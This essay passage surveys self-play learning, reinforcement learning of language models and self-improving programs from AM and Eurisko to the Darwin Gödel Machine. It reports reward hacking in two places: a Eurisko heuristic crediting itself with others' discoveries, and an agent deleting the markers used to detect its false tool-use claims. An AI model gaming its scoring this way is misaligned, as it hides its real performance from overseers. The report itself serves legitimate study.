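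In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the game's result. The network's parameters start out random, so neither output is useful at first. Before each move, the program simulates 800 lines of play. At each step, it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions in earlier lines, and that it has not tried often.

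Suppose there are three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the second leads to better positions, so it explores the moves 200, 560 and 40 times. These counts are 25%, 70% and 5% of the total, and the program picks its move according to them. It chooses the other side's moves in the same way. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Gradient descent then changes the parameters to reduce

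(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where p is the network's probability for a move, π is the share that the search gave it, and the sum runs over all the moves. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large parameters.) If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the first part is 1.2² = 1.44. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's 25%, 70% and 5%.

Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network's first guesses. The network learns to predict the search's choices, and the next search starts from these improved predictions. Samuel's program also used a slower judgement to correct a quick one, but it judged positions by features that people had written. AlphaZero's judgements ultimately depend only on the results of finished games, which a sealed machine can work out from the rules.

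| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on scoring rules people had refined over many years. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. Critics complained that Stockfish had played with little memory and a fixed minute for each move. In a longer match against Stockfish that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

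The training times are short because the researchers used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. During training, AlphaZero found the twelve openings most popular among human players, so a program can recover a good deal of human chess knowledge from the rules alone.

However, the researchers trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Chess players who learn Go still remember how to play chess and can use some of what they know about one game in the other.

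### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out which position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program whose search does not use them. MuZero turns what it observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state. It learns to predict, for any possible move, the next hidden state and any points gained. It also learns to estimate from each state which moves are promising and how well the game will go. Training only requires the hidden state to be useful for these predictions, so it does not have to resemble a board.

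MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The researchers also trained it on 57 Atari video games and scored it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester. Its median score across the games was 2,041% after 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. A version that reused past experience more reached a median of 731% after 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of play.

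The median score doesn't reflect MuZero's failures at some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored nothing. A player has to get past several hazards and fetch a key before earning any points, so a program that begins with random actions almost never receives a reward to learn from. Minsky had warned in 1961 that searches would run into this problem when most of the changes they try make no difference to the result.

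### What people still supplied

Headlines such as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) left out a good deal of human work.

| Part of the system | Samuel's program | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People | People | People |
| Simulator in which to play | People | People | People |
| Method of search | People | People | People |
| Design of the learning system | People | People | People |
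| Rules used for looking ahead | People | People | Learned |
| Features used to judge a position | People | Learned | Learned |
| Weights or parameters | Learned | Learned | Learned |

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of the games they had given AlphaZero: the rules, a network laid out to match the grid of the board, an amount of random exploration that depended on the usual number of legal moves, and a limit on the length of games. Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero see which moves were legal in the current position, but not in the positions it imagined. For chess, they also showed it the last 100 positions instead of 8 so it could predict draws correctly.

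Gary Marcus, one of the scientists who had argued against a single cortical circuit, criticised these claims in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that DeepMind's programs did not start from a blank slate, because people had designed their tree search. People had also built in convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns everywhere on the board. Marcus took the programs' success as evidence for innate structure, and he wanted researchers to build in more of it, such as ways of representing objects, places and causes.

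He was right about the search. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale used for chess players, but only 3,055 when the network chose its moves without searching. The lower rating is slightly below that of the first version of AlphaGo to beat a professional. The layout of the network seems to have mattered less. Convolution suits Go better than chess, where a pawn's possible moves depend on its row, yet AlphaZero mastered both. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid of possible chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

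Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made the best-known case for building less human knowledge into machines in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in their own understanding of the subject, which helped at first, but general methods that used more computing power eventually did better. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power. He recommended building in only methods that can discover knowledge, not the knowledge people have already discovered.

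Sutton chose his four fields with hindsight, and he would have left out any field where built-in knowledge still works better. But the progress from Samuel to MuZero supports him, since the later programs contained less knowledge of their games and played far better. He and Marcus disagree less about AlphaZero than about what to do next. Sutton would build in the search that Marcus called innate, and he also accepted convolution. Neither view gives much support to the hope of doing without human contributions, because people invented tree search and none of these programs could have invented it.

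### One configuration for 150 tasks

Researchers usually have to adjust a learning program's settings when they move it to a new kind of task. Danijar Hafner and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025). Their program, DreamerV3, learns to predict what will happen around it, then trains on predicted sequences of events instead of real ones. With the same settings for every task, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including video games and the control of simulated robots.

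One difficulty was that tasks give rewards on very different scales. Dreamer compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 10,000 into 9.2, so the same settings can handle both.

The most famous test was to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. A player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools before digging for diamonds. An earlier program from OpenAI had learned to do this with the help of about 70,000 hours of video of people playing. Dreamer saw no human play, and it found diamonds in every run within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. It averaged about 9 of the 12 milestones per game. The best of the other general methods the team tested averaged about 7, and none found a diamond.

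But the researchers chose the milestones, from the first log to the diamond, and rewarded the program for reaching each one. They also made blocks break faster, because a program that starts with random actions rarely holds a button down for long enough. Choosing the milestones brings the experiment closer to what Turing called cheating, although nobody set Dreamer's parameters by hand. The researchers also trained a new model for each task, so Dreamer is better evidence that one learning algorithm can handle many tasks than that one machine can.

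### Learning to reason from right answers

Mathematics problems with known answers are as easy to score as games. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used such problems, along with programming tasks, to test whether a language model could learn to reason without worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, also published in *Nature*, describes the experiment. The team started with a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and gave it problems to solve. A program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the model had set out its reasoning in the required format, but nobody marked the reasoning itself. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero.

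The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write the texts with positive scores. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

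On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It rose to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of many answers to each problem. The model's answers also grew longer, and it more often went back to check its steps or try another approach. But its answers mixed languages and were often hard to read, so DeepSeek added worked examples when it built R1, the version intended for users.

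The base model's further training used very little human instruction, but the model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), most of them written by people. The team acknowledged that some web pages in this text contained answers from OpenAI's models, so the text may have included worked reasoning. A network with random parameters could not have started the further training in the same way, because with about 129,000 possible tokens, its chance of producing any particular 100-token solution is about 1 in 10⁵¹¹.

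### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this kind of training gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at using the ones they have. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they let the model make n attempts at a problem, counted the c right ones, and calculated

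1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If one attempt out of four is right and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs include the right one, so the value is 0.5.

A model's average accuracy can rise while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average accuracy is 6%, but with 256 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45%, but the model will never solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

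Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 mathematics problems.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The pattern was similar on problems that the model had not trained on. In a separate test on the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had solved. In a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

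AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. In five of the six cases they could judge, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same trend. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues disputed the result in June 2025. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained model that Yue and colleagues had also tested scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

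Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Its accuracy on the logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the range stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

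ProRL's starting model had already learned from R1's worked solutions, so its success does not show what training with reward can achieve without them. Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's solutions does extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Fang Wu and colleagues retested the ProRL model and found that it had gained the ability to solve some problems but had generally lost the ability to solve a larger number.

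A more controlled experiment suggests how reward can produce something new. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model learned to apply pairs it had not practised, as well as longer chains. It did not generalise in this way when the researchers instead trained it on correct worked examples of the same tasks. The model had already learned the separate operations, but it learned a general way to combine them from reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion in its title.

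AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because its opponent was always about as strong as itself. One side won each game, so there was always something to learn. A language model has no such guarantee when a problem is far too hard for it. If it solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of eight attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used in training, has only a 3% chance of containing a right answer. A curriculum that starts with easier problems and gradually moves to harder ones can help, but someone or something has to arrange the problems.

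The dispute also depends on what it means for an ability to be "already in" the base model. With enough attempts, a random typist would solve every problem, but nobody would say the typist could do mathematics. A model that finds a proof once in 256 attempts and can't tell which attempt is right is not much more useful, unless something else checks the answers. Training that raises its success rate to 90% gives it an ability that is useful in practice, even if the base model could have written all of its solutions. But the evidence from 2025 suggests that this training mostly strengthens what the model learned from human writing, and less often produces new methods.

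### Which premises the experiments affect

The experiments do not affect premise 1, because all the machines followed their programs. Samuel's program and AlphaZero bear on premise 2, that a program contains only what its authors put into it. Samuel's supporters could say that he had put in the ideas and the machine had only decided how much weight to give them. AlphaZero's developers put in the rules of chess and a way to search, and the program learned to beat every earlier player. The rules contained its strategy only in the weak sense that the search program contained 81.

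MuZero and Dreamer weaken the argument from premise 4. Their learning algorithms are programs, consistent with that premise, but the systems learned about their worlds by acting in them. R1-Zero comes closest to the abilities that premise 3 is about, and it supports that premise more than it weakens it. A system can learn a game without any knowledge of the world outside it, but R1-Zero needed a great deal of such knowledge, which its makers supplied as human text.

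AlphaZero and Dreamer are also evidence against the claim that every kind of task needs its own algorithm. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that machines could not reach human-level intelligence without people. In every experiment, people chose the goal and built a simulated world in which the program could fail millions of times with little harm. Nobody has such a simulator for raising a child or running a company, or a reliable score for whether a program has done either well.

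## Programs that try to improve their own learning

AlphaZero got far better at chess as it trained, but it learned the same way throughout, using a rule its developers wrote to change its parameters. A machine that bootstraps must also improve how it learns. Programmers have been trying to build such machines since the 1970s.

### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat made the best-known early attempts, before he began the Cyc project. His first program, AM, explored elementary mathematics. It started with 115 concepts and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb (Lenat, 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*). AM stored each concept as a form with 25 slots, for such things as its definition, examples and worth. It also kept a list of tasks, each scored according to the reasons for doing it. AM took the task with the highest score and applied the relevant heuristics, which could fill in a slot, define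 a new concept or add another task to the list.

In one run, AM had just defined the divisors of a number. Using a heuristic for examining extreme cases, it searched for numbers with very few divisors. Only the number 1 had a single divisor. AM found 24 numbers with exactly two, such as 13, and 11 with exactly three, such as 49. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots all seemed to have exactly two divisors. AM classed this as unlikely to be a coincidence and raised its scores for the concepts involved. The user then told it to rename the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

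Within a couple of hours, AM had defined about 300 new concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. It arrived at numbers by loosening the definition of equal sets until it meant "the same length". It conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture), but it could not prove anything. As AM moved further from its initial concepts, its heuristics became less useful, and it had no way to write new ones. It never mastered remainders or the idea of "greater than", and its progress in number theory stopped.

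Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same way as other concepts, so one heuristic could operate on another. In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes a heuristic that had succeeded many times. A second heuristic was to generalise anything with such a record, so Eurisko loosened the first one's conditions by changing an "and" to an "or". The new version's conditions were met more often, but it was not relevant in any of the extra cases. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever making that change in a heuristic's conditions. This is a small example of what bootstrapping requires, because the program had learned something about how to improve its own methods.

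Eurisko's most famous success was in the war game Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship has about 50 settings with ten values each, so there are around 10⁵⁰ possible ships. Lenat added 146 concepts to the program by hand. Eurisko then made fleets fight simulated battles, looked for differences between winners and losers, and turned these into design rules that guided its next changes. Most human players entered about 20 huge ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons, and it won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

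Lenat had never played the game before the first tournament, so he could not have given Eurisko his own skill at it. But many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat also looked through the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, about a hundred times over 1,300 hours. He deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and he thought neither could have won alone.

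Eurisko was much worse at changing the code that controlled the rest of the program. Lenat had made this code editable, but Eurisko's changes to it always introduced bugs. One new heuristic quickly earned a score of nearly 999, close to the maximum. Lenat eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He could not reliably prevent such behavior while the heuristics could access all the code, so he blocked their access to a small part of it.

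### Why the programs stalled

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983) re-examined why AM had succeeded and why the same approach had failed to produce new heuristics. The explanation, which Lenat's Eurisko article gives in detail, is that AM was really changing short pieces of code in the programming language LISP. Because LISP has close ties to mathematics, such pieces often express useful mathematical ideas. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in AM's two-line definition of a set of sets produces another sensible concept. But many heuristics took more than a page of code, and small changes nearly always ruined them.

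The length of the code matters because the number of possible expressions grows very quickly with length. With 20 symbols to choose from, a program can write 3.2 million expressions of five symbols but about 10⁶⁵ of fifty. A search can find useful ideas by chance if they are short, and their length depends on the language, as with Solomonoff's method of prediction. Lenat therefore split the heuristics into many more kinds of slot, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Eurisko's changes then began to produce good heuristics. Eurisko proposed some of the new slots itself, but Lenat had designed most of the language that made its search practical.

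Even then, Eurisko's results were modest. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and classed 200 as interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, found another problem, which he describes in *Discovery Systems* (1987). He argues that a discovery program soon runs out of things to try unless it can use what it produces as material for further discoveries. For example, a program that starts with 100 concepts and combines them in pairs gets 10,000 candidates. If it can combine those too, the next round gives over 100 million.

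AM's step from sets to numbers broke this cycle. AM replaced every item in a list with the letter T, so that any list of five things became TTTTT. The heuristic that did this could not work on its own result, and AM never used it again. Lenat recognised the strings as numbers and named them accordingly, but AM had no concept of the class of all five-item lists, so some of its apparent understanding came from Lenat's reading of its output.

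These diagnoses are plausible, but researchers did little to test them. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained that Lenat's published account did not match the program closely enough for others to check his claims.

### The bootstrap fallacy

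Critics who call unlimited self-improvement a "bootstrap fallacy" most often cite AM and Eurisko. Hall reviews the arguments on both sides and asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a learning program can keep improving itself forever.

One argument against this is that the ability to learn does not by itself lead to unlimited improvement. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a ceiling, and Hall remarks that chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI. People also learn quickly in childhood and then level off. But no animal can read and edit the workings of its own brain, which is what a self-improving program is supposed to do.

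Critics also point to fifty years of failure. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed self-improvement as a topic for study. Hall writes that some of the programs that followed learned from experience, but only within an area their designers had fixed, while others were general but "learned" only when people programmed them. He thinks the experimental evidence up to 2007 supported the critics. But that evidence came from weak programs on slow computers, so we can infer little from it about stronger programs.

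Hall argues that people build new biases through experience, in reply to critics who think inductive bias must limit any fast learner. An individual may get stuck with the wrong bias, but a community can try many until somebody finds one that fits.

On the other side, Hall argues from evolution. Like AM, evolution searches for structures and then has to search a larger space built from what it has found. It should have stalled at single-celled organisms, but it didn't, so something must have kept the search manageable, and programmers might be able to copy it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all such processes must stall. But evolution took more than a billion years to get past single cells, and nobody knows how much of its later progress a computer could reproduce in a reasonable time.

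Hall argues from human uniqueness that our ancestors acquired a general, unlimited ability to learn. He points out that people have achieved far more than chimpanzees with similar genes, and that Neanderthals had larger brains than ours but kept essentially the same technology for 100,000 years. Later discoveries, including a piece of Neanderthal string that archaeologists reported in 2020, have made the contrast with Neanderthals less sharp. Culture may also explain much of the difference between people and chimpanzees, an objection that critics could also raise against Byrnes's similar argument.

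Hall finds an argument based on science most convincing. Individual scientists have poor memories, get set in their ways and die, but the scientific community keeps learning, with no obvious limit. A machine with human-level intelligence could imitate the whole community, so human-level machines would be enough for unlimited improvement. Hall concludes that AI systems must reach the level of research scientists and form a community before their improvements can lead to further improvements without limit.

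Science shows that a community of researchers can keep improving its methods, but it doesn't show that nothing else can. Hall suggests that evolution, which involved no researchers, may be another example. His estimate of how intelligent researchers must be is also too precise. He suggests that they need an IQ of about 140, and that this fits the roughly 1% of people who become scientists or engineers. But on the usual scale only about 0.4% of people score that high, and the number of scientists depends partly on how many jobs there are.

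Hall's better point is that variety keeps a search from getting stuck. That doesn't require a society of minds, since one program can keep many different candidates. His requirement also applies only to unlimited improvement, not to reaching human level. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI. Later experiments in self-improvement succeeded largely because machines became good at programming.

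### Machines that discover learning rules

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), researchers at Google tried to evolve a learning algorithm, starting from empty programs. They gave each program three parts to fill with instructions, for setting up, predicting and learning, and supplied a list of basic mathematical operations. The search tested a population of programs on simple tasks, copied the better ones with random changes, and repeated this many times.

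In the first tasks, "teacher" neural networks with random parameters labelled the data. Starting from empty programs, the search produced neural networks that learned by gradient descent, although nobody had written gradient descent into the search. The researchers then used it to find algorithms that sort small pictures into two classes. The best one was right about 84% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple neural network designed by people. When a task made it easy to memorise the examples, the search produced something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When training had to be quick, it produced algorithms that made smaller corrections over time.

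These methods were not new, and the evolved algorithms did not help to find the next ones. The search worked the same way throughout, so it did not get better at finding ways to learn.

Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) gives two critics' responses. Jonathan Bartlett again relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which do not rule out a search that suits our world. Eric Holloway says he and a colleague have proved that algorithms cannot generate endless novelty. But the title of their paper calls observing unbounded novelty "unknowable", and novelty can occur even if no one can prove that it will continue forever.

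Holloway also compares the search to a word game in which you change one letter at a time and every step must be a word. You can get from CAT to DOG through COT and COG, but there is no route from TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION. AutoML-Zero's search could also add and remove instructions, which gave it more routes than the game allows. Still, he is right that useful changes become rarer as programs get longer, as Lenat also found with heuristics.

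A method that learns which changes to make can do better than random changes. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in October 2025. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write a formula that turns rewards into targets, and training moves the system's predictions and choices towards those targets. Oh's team replaced the formula with a second neural network, and many game-playing agents learned from the targets it produced. The researchers' program then used gradient descent to change the second network so that agents learning from it would earn more reward.

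The researchers did this with 57 Atari games. The resulting rule beat every human-designed rule on those games, including MuZero's. It also beat strong existing methods on games not used to discover it, and the rules generally improved when the researchers used more varied environments. This goes further than AutoML-Zero, whose results were simple by the standards of 2020. The result is direct evidence against the idea that a machine can learn only as well as its programmers know how to teach it. But people still chose gradient descent to improve the second network, and the new rule did not replace it.

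### Loops built on language models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to suggest changes to code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes new versions of some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, normally supplied by the user, runs and scores them. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system adds only correct programs with high scores to its database, and it keeps different kinds of program so that the search does not narrow too soon.

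DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier general method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists circuit design and compiler code among its other uses.

The result closest to bootstrapping came when AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the language model it uses. It made one important operation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the program helped to build its own successor. DeepMind called such gains moderate and said that each round of improvement took months. If every round cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. If each round saved only nine-tenths as much as the one before, the total saving would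 never exceed 10%. Shorter training also does not in itself mean better learning, although engineers can use the time they save to train a larger model.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they needed to specify only after seeing what went wrong. The search depends less on one company's model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, though the comparison did not hold the amount of computing equal.

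AlphaEvolve improves code that its users give it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that edits its own code. It tries a change and measures the result, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must first prove that the change will help.

The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent looks at records of its failures, proposes a new feature for itself and writes the code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and, if the agent can still edit code, adds it to an archive. Any agent in the archive can become the next parent, but those with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen. A simple version of this rule would divide an agent's score by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that solved 50% of problems and had four offspring would get 10 points,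 while one that solved 30% and had none would get 30.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included better editing tools and ways for the agent to review its own work. The system did worse if the first agent made all the changes, so the later agents had become better at improving agents. It also did worse if each agent could build only on the latest one. This supports Hall's view that variety matters, although none of these agents was a research scientist.

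Zhang and colleagues warn that the language model had probably seen SWE-bench problems in its training. This is less likely for Polyglot, where the gain was smaller. The language model's parameters stayed the same throughout, so the agents learned to use the model better but did not make it more capable. In principle such an agent could rewrite the code that trains its model, but the researchers left this for later because it would have cost too much.

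The experiment also reproduced Eurisko's problem with cheating. The researchers asked the system to fix a fault in which agents falsely claimed to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false claims. A program that keeps whatever changes raise its score will also keep changes that cheat, so somebody has to prevent it from tampering with the scoring.

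Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. The developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey, explains that the machine instead judges an agent by its whole line of descendants.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's skill at modifying itself depends on its skill at coding, which is little help if the task is something else. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this limitation by letting the method of improvement change too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes, and it can edit both. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes such systems as fully open-ended and credits them with gains in several fields. "Fully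 open-ended" refers here to how much of their code they can change, and does not show that they would keep improving without limit.

### Chain reaction or slow accumulation

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in 2017 that runaway self-improvement is unrealistic. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) quotes him as saying that "if it were going to happen, it would already be happening." For example, programs that automate machine learning would already be inventing better programs of the same kind. Chollet added that no intelligent being we know of has ever designed anything smarter than itself.

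The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, had already used a comparison that answers Chollet's argument. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first atomic pile by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction died away until they added the 57th layer, which made it self-sustaining. Someone who used Chollet's argument at layer 56 would have been wrong, but Fermi had measured the reaction as the pile grew and could predict when this would happen. Nobody has a comparable measurement for learning programs, so the comparison shows only that early failures do not rule out later success.

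Some of what Chollet correctly said was missing in 2017 has since appeared. A program has discovered a better learning rule than people had, and coding agents have produced better coding agents. His argument is weaker now that some of these self-improvement loops work for a while. None of the experiments led to runaway improvement, although AI companies have begun to automate parts of their own research.

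In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single program could improve itself rapidly and overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how to design a mind might make this possible. Hanson thought that progress comes mostly from many small pieces of knowledge, which different people and firms discover and share, so no single program could get far ahead by working alone.

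Yudkowsky saw Eurisko as a program below the critical level, while Hanson pointed to Lenat's own conclusion that programs learn slowly because they know so little. That belief led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to write the knowledge down by hand. Its disappointing results are evidence against that method, but not against the need for the knowledge. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero in support of his view, because a fairly simple design had surpassed years of accumulated human knowledge about Go. Hanson replied that one game is little evidence of how many tools a general intelligence needs.

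Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One general design learned an enormous range of skills, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than the idea that each skill needs its own tool. But it learned them from trillions of words, mostly written by people, which fits Hanson's view. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains fit Hanson's view too, because they came from many small improvements rather than a single breakthrough. Neither man denied that machines could reach human-level intelligence. They mainly disagreed about whether one program could get there without help from the rest of the world.

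### How far the loops ran alone

| System | What it could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Concepts, heuristics and kinds of slot | The first heuristics and a protected core |
| AutoML-Zero | The learning algorithm | The basic operations, the tasks and the search |
| Oh and colleagues' system | The rule that trains the agents | The games and the method for improving the rule |
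| AlphaEvolve | The code that users submit | The problem and usually the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and way of working | The language model, the tests and the choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | The agent and its method of improvement | The tasks and the overall evolutionary search |

Several of these systems ran without anybody stepping in. The Darwin Gödel Machine could go through its 80 rounds with the same model and tests. It didn't stall as AM had, but 80 rounds are too few to show whether it eventually would. Nobody has reported a loop that kept improving indefinitely without new human input. The systems that came closest to rewriting themselves began with a language model full of human knowledge, which is far more than the short program and blank notebook Turing had in mind.

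The results most weaken the claim that a program-following machine can never reach human-level intelligence, at least when that claim rests on the fourth premise, that a learning algorithm is just another program. The premise is true, but a program can discover a learning algorithm that works better than any its programmers knew. Objectors can therefore no longer assume that what people know about learning limits how well a machine can learn.

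The evidence on whether one algorithm is enough is mixed. Oh and colleagues' single rule worked across many games, but AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine each combined a trained language model with an evolutionary search and a separate system of tests. Someone could put all of these parts into one program, much as the brain combines several learning procedures, but the program would not be the single simple method some supporters hoped for.

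The evidence best supports the claim that machines could not improve their own learning without people. Lenat had to remove Eurisko's mistakes, and experts had to work out what counted as a good answer for AlphaEvolve. Later systems do more of the proposing and testing of changes themselves, but people still decide what the tests should measure. That decision is harder to automate, because a program that can rewrite its own tests can get a perfect score without learning anything.

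## Tests of whether machines originate anything

The self-improving programs found methods that their makers did not know. Lovelace denied only that a machine could originate anything, so this does not yet refute her. Researchers have since proposed several criteria for origination, and a machine can meet one of them and fail another.

### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted a replacement for Turing's test, which a machine passes if people mistake its conversation for a person's. They complained that this rewards trickery, and that the people who build such machines know it. Their own test depends on what the builder knows. As Riedl restates it, a machine passes if it meets three conditions:

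1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. It does so by a process it can repeat, not through a hardware fluke.
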